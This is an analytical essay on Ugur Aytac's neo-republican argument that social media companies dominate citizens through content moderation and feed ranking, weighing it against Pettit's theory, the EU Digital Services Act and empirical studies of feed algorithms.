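# Ugur Aytac's "Digital Domination: Social Media and Contestatory Democracy"

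## What does the article claim, and what does it take from Philip Pettit?

Ugur Aytac's *Digital Domination: Social Media and Contestatory Democracy* is an article in political theory about the power that social media companies hold over public debate. Aytac was a lecturer at the University of Amsterdam when the journal *Political Studies* accepted the article on 8 April 2022 and published it online later that year.

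The article belongs to neo-republicanism, a school of political philosophy that draws on the Roman republic and is unrelated to the American Republican Party. Neo-republicans think people are free when nobody dominates them, meaning that nobody holds unchecked power to interfere in their choices. Most of the article's concepts come from Philip Pettit, a philosopher at Princeton and the school's best-known theorist.

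Aytac argues that social media companies dominate people as citizens. Citizens now do much of their arguing, protesting and organising on a few platforms. The companies that run those platforms decide who may speak there and who gets a hearing, by removing posts and accounts and by running the algorithms that rank what each user sees. They do not answer to citizens for these decisions. Aytac calls this "quasi-public domination" because the companies are private but their power affects people in a public role, as citizens using their political rights. He therefore thinks it a mistake to treat it as ordinary private power, like a boss's power over a worker's hours.

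### What domination is

Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, starts from the Roman contrast between the slave, who depended on a master's will, and the free person, who could choose without anyone's permission. A slave with an indulgent master might do as they pleased for years and still be a slave. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), neo-republicans turned to this idea because they were unhappy with a common liberal view, made famous by Isaiah Berlin, that freedom is the absence of interference. That view implies that a slave is free for as long as the master doesn't interfere, which neo-republicans find absurd.

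Pettit builds the concept from a single choice. Suppose a person can do X, Y or Z. Another agent interferes by removing one of these options, replacing it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of those things. The agent can remove an option by force or just by controlling the agenda. Replacing an option includes attaching a penalty to it, so that "speak" becomes "speak and risk your job". Misrepresentation covers deceit and manipulation. Aytac puts the same idea in terms of a "choice menu", meaning the options open to a person and the burdens attached to each. Interference narrows this menu, for example by making an option more burdensome.

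That breadth matters for the argument because platforms seldom make it impossible to say something. More often they make it harder to say, or less likely to reach anyone. Pettit names Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer as philosophers of freedom who hold that only removing an option counts as interference. A reader who agrees with them will find much less to object to in a feed algorithm than Aytac does.

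For Pettit, domination is the *capacity* to interfere at will, whether or not anyone uses it. In an example that could almost come from Aytac's article, he describes an employer who has the power to fire a worker for speaking out for or against the government, but who lets the worker say anything at election time. The worker can speak freely only because the employer allows it, and Pettit already counts that as domination. He makes the same point with Torvald and Nora, the married couple in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. Even if Torvald wished his wife nothing but good and regretted the power that law gives him over her, he would still have that power, and Nora would still need a change in the law.

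Neo-republicans call power of this sort "arbitrary". Pettit uses the word to mean that the power is unchecked, and he warns against taking it to mean that the holder uses the power badly. Aytac follows him in treating power over someone's choice menu as arbitrary when that person has no control over it. The check has to come from outside the holder, because if a master's own conscience were enough, a kindly master's slave would be free. Someone can also be interfered with without being dominated, if the interference is on their own terms. Pettit's example is Ulysses, whose sailors keep him at the mast because he told them to.

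Pettit does not object to all unchecked power, since nearly everyone is exposed to some. His complaint becomes serious when the power reaches what he calls the basic liberties, the choices that matter most for living well in a given society. These include communicating and associating with others, and Pettit says the list changes with technology and culture, so Aytac can argue that taking part in online debate now belongs on it. The basic liberties need only enough protection to pass the "eyeball test", which requires that people be able to look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Exposure to a trivial penalty does not fail the test. Aytac thinks platform users probably fail it, because they have to take care not to offend the moderators if they want to keep their accounts. The test leaves open whether losing an account is trivial, so that remains a matter of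 judgement.

### Why citizens need more than a vote

Roman republicans had separate words for domination by the state (*imperium*) and domination by private parties (*dominium*), as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and Pettit keeps the distinction. Private domination can occur between spouses, between employers and workers, or between companies and consumers. Pettit treats it as a matter of social justice, to be remedied through family law, employment law, and welfare that spares people from having to accept a bad master. But a state strong enough to provide these protections could itself dominate people, which Pettit treats as a question of political legitimacy.

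A state cannot avoid interfering with its citizens, because it makes laws and punishes people who break them. In *On the People's Terms*, his 2012 book on democracy, Pettit argues that this coercion does not dominate citizens so long as they share equally in controlling it. Collectively, they are then in something like Ulysses's position, though no single citizen gives the orders. Each citizen can ask for something more modest, which Pettit illustrates with someone who learns that the government will build a prison in their backyard. If the system of control is good enough, that person has reason to put the decision down to tough luck rather than to officials' hostility toward people like them.

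Elections let citizens choose who governs, but they leave much outside citizens' control. Pettit (2004) argues in *Depoliticizing Democracy* that representatives' interest in winning the next election, for themselves and their party, can distort the decisions they control. A permanent minority can also lose every time even though everyone has an equal vote. Pettit raises this problem against the philosopher Niko Kolodny. Even a badly gerrymandered system could meet Kolodny's formal standard of equal influence.

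So citizens also need to be able to challenge particular decisions between elections, in the courts, the media and the streets. Pettit calls a system in which they can do this effectively a contestatory democracy. Aytac stresses that it is demanding, because somebody has to watch the government and be ready to organise against it. Pettit does not expect every citizen to be an activist, but anyone who needs to protest must have the means to do so and must get a proper hearing.

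Scattered protests and arguments do not obviously amount to *control*, because most challenges fail and the challengers want different things. Pettit's answer is a process he calls the acceptability game, which he explains most fully in a later essay, *The Two Roles of Deliberation in Democracy* (2024). There he describes a town meeting about flood defences. A resident will persuade nobody to back a scheme by saying that it best protects her own house. She needs a reason that her neighbours cannot dismiss as irrelevant, such as the scheme's cost or the number of homes it covers. They may still disagree with her about whether the reason is true or how much it matters, but they have unintentionally agreed that it is the right kind of reason.

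As this happens across thousands of arguments, a society builds up a stock of considerations that everyone accepts as relevant to political debate. People who appeal to other considerations meet with derision, and since people care about esteem, most of them conform. Pettit's American examples include the principle that separate is not equal, the rule that officials should declare conflicts of interest, and the expectation that the public will help victims of a natural disaster. Even politicians who reject such standards have to pretend to hold them. As Aytac summarises the last step, proposals that violate the accepted norms drop off the agenda, and sometimes a movement presses long enough that a new norm becomes law. Citizens thereby steer government through the norms that their arguments produce, without any common plan.

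The process can go wrong if the people talking also have to reach a decision together, because the stronger ones can hold out for better terms and the discussion turns into bargaining. Pettit therefore wants ordinary citizens to discuss public questions "offline" (away from the point of decision, not off the internet), in places such as workplaces, unions, churches and sports clubs. But each of these groups might settle on its own private currency. Pettit quotes David Hume's remark that honour is no check on a man in a party, because he can be sure that his own side will approve of him. Pettit's safeguard, which he takes from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, is a public sphere that connects the groups. Some people belong to several groups, the media report what the groups say, and each group eventually has to make its case to outsiders.

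Pettit's theory is vulnerable to social media at this point, and he knows it. In the same essay he asks whether common standards can still emerge where people retreat into "ghettoes of the like-minded". He does not settle the question. He observes that even the United States, for all its divisions, retains many shared standards, which is true but is little evidence that the country could still produce new ones. Pettit also describes the problem as something that has happened to the public: there is too much output, people take refuge from it, and mass media find a sectarian audience profitable. Aytac instead sees an agent with power. If a handful of companies control the connections between groups, then citizens can contest their government only with the companies' permission, much as the worker in Pettit's example can speak only with the employer's.

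### Sorting domination by the role it affects

Pettit's scheme doesn't easily accommodate this. A company is a private party, so its power over users counts as private domination, to be dealt with under social justice alongside bad marriages and bad jobs. Aytac proposes to classify domination instead by which of a person's roles the power affects, which he calls its "target domain". People make some choices as members of a family, others as workers, and others as citizens. Anyone who can arbitrarily interfere with their political speech or their part in democratic life dominates them as citizens.

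Aytac begins with a husband who dominates his wife through the ordinary workings of a patriarchal household. The husband has power over her domestic labour, her intimate life, and how far she may be seen in public. Aytac calls this domination private because it runs fairly independently of the institutions through which citizens influence government, though he accepts the feminist slogan that the personal is political. If the husband can also effectively curb her political rights, he gains power over a different set of choices and dominates her as a citizen as well as a wife.

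Platform power is harder to distinguish from corporate lobbying, which also lets private money distort democracy. Radical republicans, who locate domination in social and economic structures as well as in particular agents, had written about this kind of concentrated private power before Aytac did. He distinguishes the two cases with an analogy. A lobbyist, who reaches citizens only through the state, is like an outsider who persuades or pressures a slave's master to treat the slave in a certain way. A platform is like an outsider who somehow acquires the power to torture or humiliate the slave directly, and so becomes a second master. Aytac thinks this is worse, other things being equal, because a second master adds another independent source of domination and makes escape or resistance more complicated.

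The analogy shows that direct and indirect power differ, but it is less convincing as a ranking of the two. A lobbyist whom the master always obeyed would have all of the master's power, and most slaves would rather face a second master who could only insult them than such a lobbyist. The ranking depends heavily on the qualification "other things being equal", and in real politics the two kinds of power are rarely equal in other respects.

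The new scheme also has an odd implication that Aytac does not discuss. If a state had unchecked power to decide whom people may marry, the choices it threatened would belong to family life. Sorting strictly by target would make this private domination, yet few neo-republicans would hesitate to call it public. In practice Aytac uses both tests, since "quasi-public" describes a private holder and a public target. The term makes better sense as an addition to Pettit's two categories than as a replacement for the principle behind them.

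Aytac thinks it matters what the platforms' power is called, partly because the classification affects how urgent the problem is. Pettit holds that public domination is more pressing than private domination because when citizens lose control of the state, they can no longer rely on it to protect them from each other, and private domination spreads. If platforms weaken citizens' control of the state, they contribute to the same harm and deserve higher priority. This is a good argument, but the urgency depends on platforms actually weakening that control. A platform that could silence some citizens without doing so would still wrong them, but the label alone would not make the wrong urgent.

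His other reason concerns remedies. Treating platform power as private domination suggests that the democratic state should regulate it, which Aytac thinks places too much trust in the state. Drawing on the political theorists David Watkins and Steven Klein, he argues that private actors already help to shape the state that is supposed to restrain them. He does not reject regulation, but he wants theorists to leave more room for social movements, organised users and workers, and non-profit alternatives.

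Pettit's most recent paper suggests that Aytac has read him correctly. In it, Pettit still maintains that law is necessary and sufficient for protecting citizens from one another. He allows for some self-help, such as filing for divorce or organising a strike, but describes these as options that the law permits. He also concedes that social norms can sometimes restrain the powerful where the law does not reach. None of this deals with a private party that influences how citizens come to control the law.

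### Husbands, employers and platforms

Defining quasi-public domination as a private actor's domination of people as citizens makes the concept too broad. It covers any husband who can keep his wife from a meeting, as well as the employer in Pettit's example, who can fire a worker for a political opinion. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson calls employers' power of this kind "private government", and her 2017 book of that title discusses how they can curb workers' free speech. Aytac acknowledges the similarity in a note, but prefers his own term because he wants to emphasise large-scale power that changes political institutions and processes as a whole. In a second note he grants that families and firms can also interfere with political rights, but says social media companies differ because their power is "extremely centralized".

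That sounds like a difference of degree. Platforms may not even be worse for the individual, since a worker who loses a job over a political remark has usually lost more than a user who loses an account. If the category depended only on how each person's options are affected, there would be no reason to include Facebook and exclude a mid-sized employer with strong opinions.

The case is better at the level of the political system, and a distinction of Pettit's that Aytac does not use in this connection makes it stronger. Pettit distinguishes between an existing agent being able to interfere with you and the possibility that such an agent might come into being. He counts only the first as domination, which is his reply to critics who say that his theory makes everyone always dominated, because any group of people might gang up on anyone. A million husbands, each able to silence one wife, might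 together do enormous damage to public debate. But no husband can decide that a subject shall disappear from it, and the million of them are not an organisation that could. The same is true of employers, who differ in their politics and mostly do not coordinate. A social media company, however, can adopt a rule that applies to every user it has. Enough centralisation creates an agent with power over debate as a whole, and that does look like a difference in kind.

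It is unclear how far a dominator's power must reach to threaten the system. Some employers dominate a whole town, and a very large one might come close to a small platform. Aytac admits that a single platform probably can't stop a message from spreading altogether, because there are others, but he thinks there are so few major platforms that each has a substantial effect. Husbands can also do more harm to the system than the last paragraph suggested. Where they share the same patriarchal norms, they can keep women out of politics very thoroughly without anyone deciding to do so. Aytac sets such cases aside by using Pettit's agent-centred theory, on the ground that companies' power is centralised and under their intentional control.

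The category is therefore worth keeping, but with a narrower definition than the one Aytac first gives. Interference with somebody's political choices is too common to distinguish anything new. The new element could be a private agent that can, by its own decision, change the terms on which citizens in general challenge those in power. Whether Facebook or YouTube is such an agent depends on how much of public debate passes through the platform and how easily people can take that debate elsewhere.

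## How does content moderation give companies power over citizens?

Of the two kinds of power that Aytac discusses, content moderation (removing posts and suspending accounts under a platform's own rules) is more direct than ranking. His argument about moderation has five steps:

1. Platforms ban such things as hate speech and nudity. People disagree about what those words cover, so somebody has to interpret the rules.
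2. The company interprets them, and citizens have no democratic control over how it does so.
3. Citizens need the big platforms if they are to challenge powerful people effectively.
4. Leaving costs so much that a user who stays has not consented to the company's power in any sense that matters.
5. The company can therefore interfere arbitrarily in citizens' political speech, so it dominates them as citizens.

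As examples of the disagreement in step 1, Aytac mentions Black activists who complained that Facebook silenced them for writing about racism, and other critics who thought Facebook was too permissive about misogyny. Both complaints could be right, but his conclusion would hold even if the moderators had judged every such case correctly.

In 2020 Twitter suspended the account of Lawyers for Civil Rights, a non-profit in Boston, after the group posted support for the Black Lives Matter movement. The timing doesn't prove that Twitter objected to the message, but Aytac's argument doesn't depend on Twitter's motive. Even if Twitter had had an excellent reason, or had never touched the account, the lawyers would still have been campaigning on a platform whose owner could cut them off without giving them a say. They would have been like slaves whose master is indulgent but still has power over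 them.

Step 1 matters less than it seems to, because the company could replace even a rule so precise that nobody had to interpret it. In January 2025, for example, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that the company would stop using outside fact-checkers in the United States and let users write corrective notes instead. Meta also dropped some of its restrictions on what people may say about subjects such as immigration and gender. Neither the people who thought the old rules stifled legitimate opinion nor those who thought they protected minorities had a vote on the old rules or the new ones.

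### Flagging tools and the Oversight Board

Companies let outsiders take some part in moderation. Users can flag posts they think break the rules, and Facebook has set up an Oversight Board that can uphold or reverse its decisions about content. Aytac thinks these measures fall short because Pettit requires citizens' access to such channels to be unconditional, and these channels exist only as long as company executives want them.

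This seems right about flagging, which only draws a moderator's attention to something. The Oversight Board is a harder case because it can tell the company it was wrong. But the company decides how far the Board's authority extends. In April 2025 the Board complained that Meta had announced its January changes hastily and outside its regular procedure, but the new rules were already in use. Aytac's objection would be weaker against a board the company could not abolish or bypass. Even then, citizens would have no more control over its members than they now have over the moderators.

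### Can people go elsewhere?

This matters largely because people can't easily take their arguments elsewhere. Aytac cites research showing that social movements use social media to amplify their message and coordinate, and that politicians' visibility there affects their votes and donations. He also cites a report that social media are the main source of news for most Americans, though his argument needs only the weaker claim that public attention is so concentrated on a few platforms that a person shut out of them loses an important political resource. Pettit holds that if you depend on me for the resources you need to choose something, I have uncontrolled power over that choice. Suspended users keep their vote and their legal right to protest, but they lose some of their means of getting public attention.

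Leaving a platform is hard because of network effects, which make it more useful to each user the more other people use it. Somebody who moves alone to a small rival leaves the audience behind. If everybody moved together they might be no worse off, but no individual can bring that about. Aytac thinks older media are a poor substitute because citizens are mostly just an audience for them. Local forums and associations let people speak, but reaching strangers still requires larger media. He accepts that people could sometimes achieve the same results without social media, but he counts the extra effort this would take as a narrowing of their choice menu.

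Making political speech harder is not enough on its own to count as domination. A printer who raises the price of leaflets makes political speech more expensive, but nobody would say that the printer dominates citizens. The burden has to leave people without a reasonable alternative, and whether it does varies a great deal. A campaign group with a long mailing list might easily survive a suspension from a platform, while a new group without one might permanently lose its audience.

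Aytac's term "near-monopoly" is also misleading if it suggests a single venue. The EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms, reserves its strictest duties for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, lists services run by Meta, X, TikTok and LinkedIn among them, and the European Commission added Reddit in August 2026.

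But the number of platforms overstates the choice, because some have the same owner. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that reviews disputes between users and platforms, counted 12,400 disputes within its remit in the year to March 2026 (*Transparency Report*, 2026). More than four-fifths concerned Facebook or Instagram, and a user who leaves one for the other is still subject to Meta's rules. The Centre also received more than 14,000 requests to review account suspensions in the ten months after it began accepting them. People seldom go to such trouble over something they can easily replace. Many of them probably wanted their photographs, friends or customers back, though, so the figure is weak evidence of how much people depend on platforms for politics.

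Another objection is that it seems odd to say social media companies have made citizens less free, because most citizens had almost no way of addressing the public before these platforms existed. Aytac replies that benefiting from a relationship doesn't settle who has power within it, and draws an analogy to debt. A loan gives the borrower new options, but the lender may later be able to use the debt to interfere with what the borrower does.

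I think the reply succeeds, because people can be better off than before and still be in somebody's power. But unlike a debtor, a user can walk away by closing their account, so the analogy works only if something else makes leaving hard. The argument therefore depends again on network effects. The reply also leaves open whether the trade is worth making, since someone could accept that Facebook dominates them and still prefer that to having no audience.

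### Did newspapers and broadcasters have the same power?

According to Aytac, platform owners' power has a different source from that of the private owners who controlled much of the press and broadcasting throughout the twentieth century. Newspaper owners were powerful because they were rich, and public funding or pooled donations could create rivals to them. Network effects favour whichever platform is already large, so money alone is less likely to produce a serious competitor.

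Aytac also distinguishes domination from unequal influence. A wealthy person with plenty of free time can do more politics than a busy poor person, but that doesn't give them power over what the poor person may say. Aytac thinks corporate newspapers and broadcasters similarly give some people far more influence than others, but directly control only the speech of their own journalists. Brown (2026), in *Democracy Needs Reach*, shows that unequal influence can support a separate complaint. Drawing on Niko Kolodny, he argues that platforms deny citizens an equal opportunity to influence politics, which could be true even if nobody dominated anybody.

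The distinction is sound, but it doesn't separate newspapers from platforms as clearly as Aytac suggests. A citizen in 1960 who wanted to address the whole country usually needed an editor's permission. If depending on someone else for an important political resource is enough for domination, editors dominated that citizen too. Money wasn't always the only obstacle to starting a rival either, since broadcasting frequencies were scarce. Platforms reach further into ordinary life and so have more power, because they govern what millions of people say to each other and not just what a few get to publish, but some of that power is old. If Aytac conceded this, he would have to give up part of his claim to have found a novel type of domination, but his case against the platforms would still stand.

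### Is each interference too small to matter?

Aytac argues that small interferences with users add up, an idea that republican theorists call "micro-domination". A suspension can be a small interference because the user can often open another account, which may go unnoticed for a long time since moderators rely heavily on reports from other users. Aytac's example of how such interferences add up is Facebook's removal of breastfeeding photographs under its ban on nudity. Losing one photograph may be a minor annoyance, but he argues that thousands of removals reinforce patriarchal norms about women's bodies and where people may see them.

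This shows that the total harm can be serious, but the objection was that no individual suffers serious domination, and adding up many trivial cases doesn't obviously change that. The photographs are better evidence of how centralised a platform's power is, since a single rule covered all of them. Norms about what people may show in public are also the sort that Pettit expects citizens to work out by arguing with each other.

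Losing an account is not always trivial. A replacement account starts without the old one's followers, and its owner can keep speaking only by staying unnoticed, which is hard to reconcile with Pettit's eyeball test.

### Does regulation put citizens in control?

The most important objection is that democratic states already regulate platforms. If citizens control the state and the state controls the companies, then citizens indirectly control the companies. Aytac doubts this for three reasons. Laws use vague terms such as "incitement", so companies decide what counts, much as managers interpret the labour laws that are supposed to restrain them. When laws are more precise and punish companies for leaving illegal posts up, companies have an incentive to remove too much. Legislators also act more slowly than the technology changes.

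Aytac wrote before the Digital Services Act applied, and users now have considerably more rights than they did then. Under the text published by the Council of the EU, a platform that removes or demotes a post, or suspends an account, must tell the user why, including the facts it relied on, the law or rule at issue, and whether it used automated tools to reach the decision. Users have at least six months to appeal to the platform for free, and the platform may not use software alone to decide the appeal. They can also take the dispute to a certified independent body at little or no cost. That body cannot impose a binding settlement, but users keep any right they have to go to court.

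People have used these rights to appeal 165 million decisions to the platforms themselves, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). An appeal is therefore often worth making, but the figures cover all kinds of content, so they don't measure how often platforms wrongly removed political speech.

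Outside review has had more mixed results. Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with the platform in 59% of the nearly 3,000 cases where it could examine the content. This is not an error rate for moderation in general, because people presumably bring the cases they expect to win. Many of the cases also concerned posts that a platform had left up. In about 7,000 other cases, 72% of all its decisions, the Centre found for the user by default because the platform did not supply the content. The problem was worst for suspended accounts. By the end of March 2026, the Centre had been able to review the content and reach a decision in fewer than 150 of more than 5,000 eligible disputes. Its decisions took 65 days on average, a long time for someone suspended during an election campaign.

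A decision in the user's favour may also change nothing. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports figures from User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin where Eder and Russo work. The final outcome matched the body's recommendation in nearly 90% of cases at TikTok and about 13% at Meta. User Rights has an interest in platforms taking its decisions seriously, but the gap between the two companies is too large to dismiss for that reason. The same law protects users much better where the company chooses to cooperate, which is a milder version of Aytac's complaint about the Oversight Board.

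The Commission has stronger powers. Peers explains that it can fine the largest platforms up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover, or accept binding commitments from them instead. But its record gives some support to Aytac's point that the law is slow. The Commission investigated X for two years before issuing its first fine under the Act, according to MLex's *As EU DSA enforcement ramps up, 2026 will be a crucial year*. It fined X €120 million for breaching transparency rules, and Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the US government is joining the effort to overturn the fine.

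Meta's appeals system is a more telling case. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) reports that the Commission opened proceedings in April 2024 and provisionally found in October 2025 that users could not explain why they were appealing or submit evidence. Meta promised to add a text box and let users attach up to three files, and the Commission made that promise legally binding on 30 November 2026. Meta has four months to comply, so users may wait almost three years from the start of the proceedings before they can explain their appeals. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, notes that the Commission now has no other open proceedings on Meta's moderation and appeals. She also quotes a campaigner against online censorship who has documented more than 700 reports across Europe this year. The campaigner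 says account holders have mostly failed to get meaningful redress under the Act.

The evidence on excessive removal is weaker. Szczepanski (2026), in *DSA : Strengthening Platform Moderation*, interprets the Commission's data as showing that the Act made automatic moderation stricter. But the number of successful appeals is not enough to establish this, because we would also need to know what platforms would have removed without the Act. The Act also discourages excessive removal by requiring companies to consider freedom of expression when they enforce their rules and to reverse decisions that turn out to be unfounded.

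Whether such rights amount to control in Pettit's sense depends on which of his standards applies. His standard for private power is mainly that the law should protect people from it. By that standard, a worker might be secure enough with a good law against unfair dismissal and a tribunal to enforce it, without any say in the staff handbook. A well-enforced Digital Services Act could protect users in a similar way. It would also meet Aytac's complaint about goodwill, because a company cannot repeal the Act when it becomes inconvenient. Judging by the figures for Meta, enforcement is not yet good enough.

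Pettit sets a higher standard for the state, requiring that citizens share equally in controlling its power. If Aytac is right to call platform power quasi-public, this standard seems more fitting for platforms too, and even perfect enforcement of users' appeal rights would not meet it. Appeals Centre Europe checks whether a platform followed its own policies, taking human rights into account, so a user can win by showing that the company misapplied a rule but generally not by showing that citizens would reject the rule. The Commission reports that 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced companies' own terms rather than removing content reported as illegal. The Act constrains those terms by requiring the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to fundamental rights and public debate, which can mean changing their rules. But companies still write the terms, and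 they must inform users of significant changes without having to consult them.

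## How can a feed algorithm dominate anyone?

A company can also affect political speech without deleting anything. Its feed algorithm determines who sees a post and how prominently it appears. Aytac argues that this gives companies power over how people argue, which is a choice people rarely notice they are making.

Aytac distinguishes three "modes of engagement". In the deliberative mode, a citizen sincerely tries to exchange reasons with people who disagree. In the antagonistic mode, she relies on rhetoric and on values she won't compromise, and is willing to cut the discussion short. The mixed mode combines the two. None of them is always best. He imagines a citizen who refuses to debate racists politely, because doing so would help make racism seem reasonable, but who wants a careful discussion of euthanasia, where she sees a large grey area.

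The choice is political because it affects how disputes turn out. Opponents of racism who patiently weigh its merits have already conceded that it is open to debate. In the dispute over euthanasia, however, the two sides may never discover which safeguards both could accept if they treat each other as monsters. Pettit's acceptability game needs both reasoned discussion and derision.

Aytac uses work by the political theorist Afsoun Afsahi to answer the possible objection that people don't choose a mode at all, because some are simply more hot-tempered than others. Afsahi argues that willingness to deliberate often depends on self-interest, with people more likely to deliberate when they benefit from looking reasonable. If so, whoever controls those benefits can influence how people argue.

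### How ranking changes the cost of an argument

Social media companies make money by keeping people engaged, which means clicking, commenting and scrolling. Drawing on the legal scholar Kyle Langvardt, Aytac holds that group loyalty and negative emotion keep people engaged more reliably than careful reasoning does. An algorithm that maximises engagement will therefore favour hostile and one-sided posts, and will show like-minded users more of each other. Someone who wants to deliberate then has more trouble reaching people who disagree with her, and those she reaches are more likely to be angry.

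In an invented example, a woman wants to influence the debate over a bill to legalise euthanasia. She can write a careful post and answer the replies, or write an angry one and ignore them.

| Ranking | Post | Effort | Readers | Effort per 1,000 readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest first | Careful | 60 minutes | 500 | 120 minutes |
| Newest first | Angry | 10 minutes | 500 | 20 minutes |
| By engagement | Careful | 90 minutes | 150 | 600 minutes |
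| By engagement | Angry | 10 minutes | 2,000 | 5 minutes |

The careful post takes longer under the engagement ranking because more of the replies are hostile. Reaching a given number of people now takes her five times as much effort as before with careful argument, and a quarter as much with anger. She can still publish either post, so the company hasn't removed an option. In Pettit's terms, it has replaced the option of making a careful case to 500 people with the option of making a careful case to 150 people and putting up with more abuse.

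Effort per reader is a crude measure, because she might reasonably prefer 150 readers who think about what she wrote to 2,000 who cheer. Aytac doesn't say how much a burden has to grow before it matters. But if she depends on the platform for her audience, a fivefold increase is hard to dismiss as trivial.

### Would a civil algorithm dominate people too?

Aytac thinks it would. If the company reversed its bias so that the angry post reached only 50 people, it would take 200 minutes to reach a thousand readers with angry posts, ten times as long as in the chronological feed. Aytac grants that such an algorithm could encourage desirable attitudes and make debate more civil. But it would also narrow citizens' choice menu by making it harder to confront their opponents, or to find allies and form a group around a shared grievance.

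Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this on real users in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. One of their rankings used software to score posts, promoting those that scored highly for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and demoting those that scored highly for insults, moral outrage and similar qualities. Aytac's opponent of racism may want to express moral outrage. The volunteers had agreed to take part and could uninstall the software, but a company that imposed the same ranking on everybody would be deciding for a whole society how angry its politics should be.

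The symmetry claim means that Aytac's argument doesn't rest on a preference for polite debate, but it may count too much as domination, because every ranking makes some way of arguing harder. Even a chronological feed favours people who post several times a day over people who take a day to think. Aytac compares how hard it is to deliberate with how hard it was before the company introduced a given algorithm, but posts appeared in some order then too, so that baseline isn't neutral. If making deliberation harder were enough for domination, any platform with a feed would dominate its users, including one that the users ran themselves.

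Aytac says in a note that the power to narrow people's options is not sufficient for domination. Algorithms dominate to the extent that citizens don't effectively control that power. Pettit's theory treats law the same way. A platform has to put posts in some order, so whether ranking dominates people depends on who controls the order.

The argument works once the note is added, but hostility then matters much less to it. Companies dominate citizens because they decide what to reward, regardless of what they choose. A company that stopped rewarding hostility would have as much power as before. The harm that outrage does to public debate is a separate complaint, which people could make even about an algorithm they had chosen democratically.

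### Are echo chambers overstated?

Much of the research that Aytac cites concerns echo chambers, in which people hear mainly from those who agree with them. The evidence was mixed when he wrote. In 2018 Elizabeth Dubois and Grant Blank argued that critics had overstated the problem, because people interested in politics or who use a variety of media tend to avoid echo chambers. Aytac counters with work that found significant polarising tendencies, including an experiment by Hunt Allcott and colleagues in which people deactivated Facebook in 2018. Leaving Facebook reduced political polarisation, but because the participants gave up the whole platform, the experiment doesn't show how much Facebook's algorithm contributed.

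Aytac responded by moderating his claim. He wrote that if the sceptics were right, the dominating effects of algorithms would apply only to users who tend to form echo chambers.

More recent evidence mostly supports the sceptics. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, analysed what all active adult Facebook users in the United States saw in 2020. Most of it came from like-minded sources, but little of it was political information or news. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, reports that only 20.6% of users got more than three-quarters of what they saw from like-minded sources. That is still about 40 million people, so Aytac's subset would not be small. Echo chambers also exist offline, where they are larger, according to the review *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital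 Media*.

Nyhan and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they reduced the like-minded content in 23,377 users' feeds by about a third for three months around the 2020 election. Those users saw more content from the other side and less uncivil language, but there was no detectable effect on any of eight measures of their attitudes, including how extreme their views were and how they felt about the opposing party.

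It isn't clear that Facebook's algorithm was making the echo chambers worse. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a sample of Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months during the same election. Iyer reports that like-minded sources made up 53.7% of what people saw in Facebook's algorithmic feed and 48.1% in the chronological one. But the algorithmic feed also contained more from the opposing side (20.7% against 18.7%). For political content, *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* reports that the algorithm showed people less from like-minded sources than the chronological feed did.

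### Do users choose their own bubbles?

Another objection is that people put themselves in bubbles and algorithms merely help. Aytac cites a 2015 study of Facebook by Eytan Bakshy and colleagues, who found that users' own choices limited their exposure to opposing views more than the ranking did.

Aytac replies that this objection treats the user's choices as fixed, when they shape the feed and the feed in turn shapes her later choices. Suppose someone clicks on a few furious posts about immigration in March. The algorithm uses those clicks to predict what she wants, and by June her feed contains little else. She can still look for other views, but she now has to search for them, so her earlier choices have made it harder to choose differently. Aytac supports this with a laboratory study of search algorithms rather than social media feeds.

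A later experiment on X provides better support. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm became more likely to follow conservative political activists, which changed what they would see even without the algorithm. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in their chronological feeds than in those of people who had never switched.

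Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Users who moved from it to a chronological feed did not significantly change their political opinions or the types of accounts they followed. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because these users kept following accounts they had found through the algorithm. They acknowledge the possibility that people who deliberately choose a chronological feed also differ from other users in ways the survey did not measure.

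So Aytac seems right that the algorithm has a causal role of its own. That alone doesn't make the result attributable to the company in the sense that matters to republican theory. With a newspaper subscription, too, a choice made in March limits what one reads in June, and nobody thinks the subscriber is dominated. But a social media company, unlike a newspaper, also decides which of a user's actions count as choices. If she stares at a post because it appals her, the algorithm may treat that as a request for more, and she has no say in whether it should.

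### Do hostile feeds make people more hostile?

Feeds can become much less hostile without people becoming less polarised. Guess and colleagues tested a chronological feed on Facebook that, according to Iyer, cut uncivil content by almost half. It also increased content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds. Yet the researchers found no significant change in affective polarisation, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and about the other one.

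Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on affective polarisation either, but they found that turning on X's algorithm moved people's opinions to the right. The shift was 0.12 standard deviations on an index of views about policy and current events. For example, people who had switched to the algorithm were 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

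A company could move public opinion in one direction while everyone went on arguing exactly as before. This power may be more worrying than the one Aytac describes, and his account of modes doesn't capture it. Pettit counts manipulation as interference, so a republican could object to it, but would have to explain why showing people more conservative posts is manipulative when a conservative newspaper is not.

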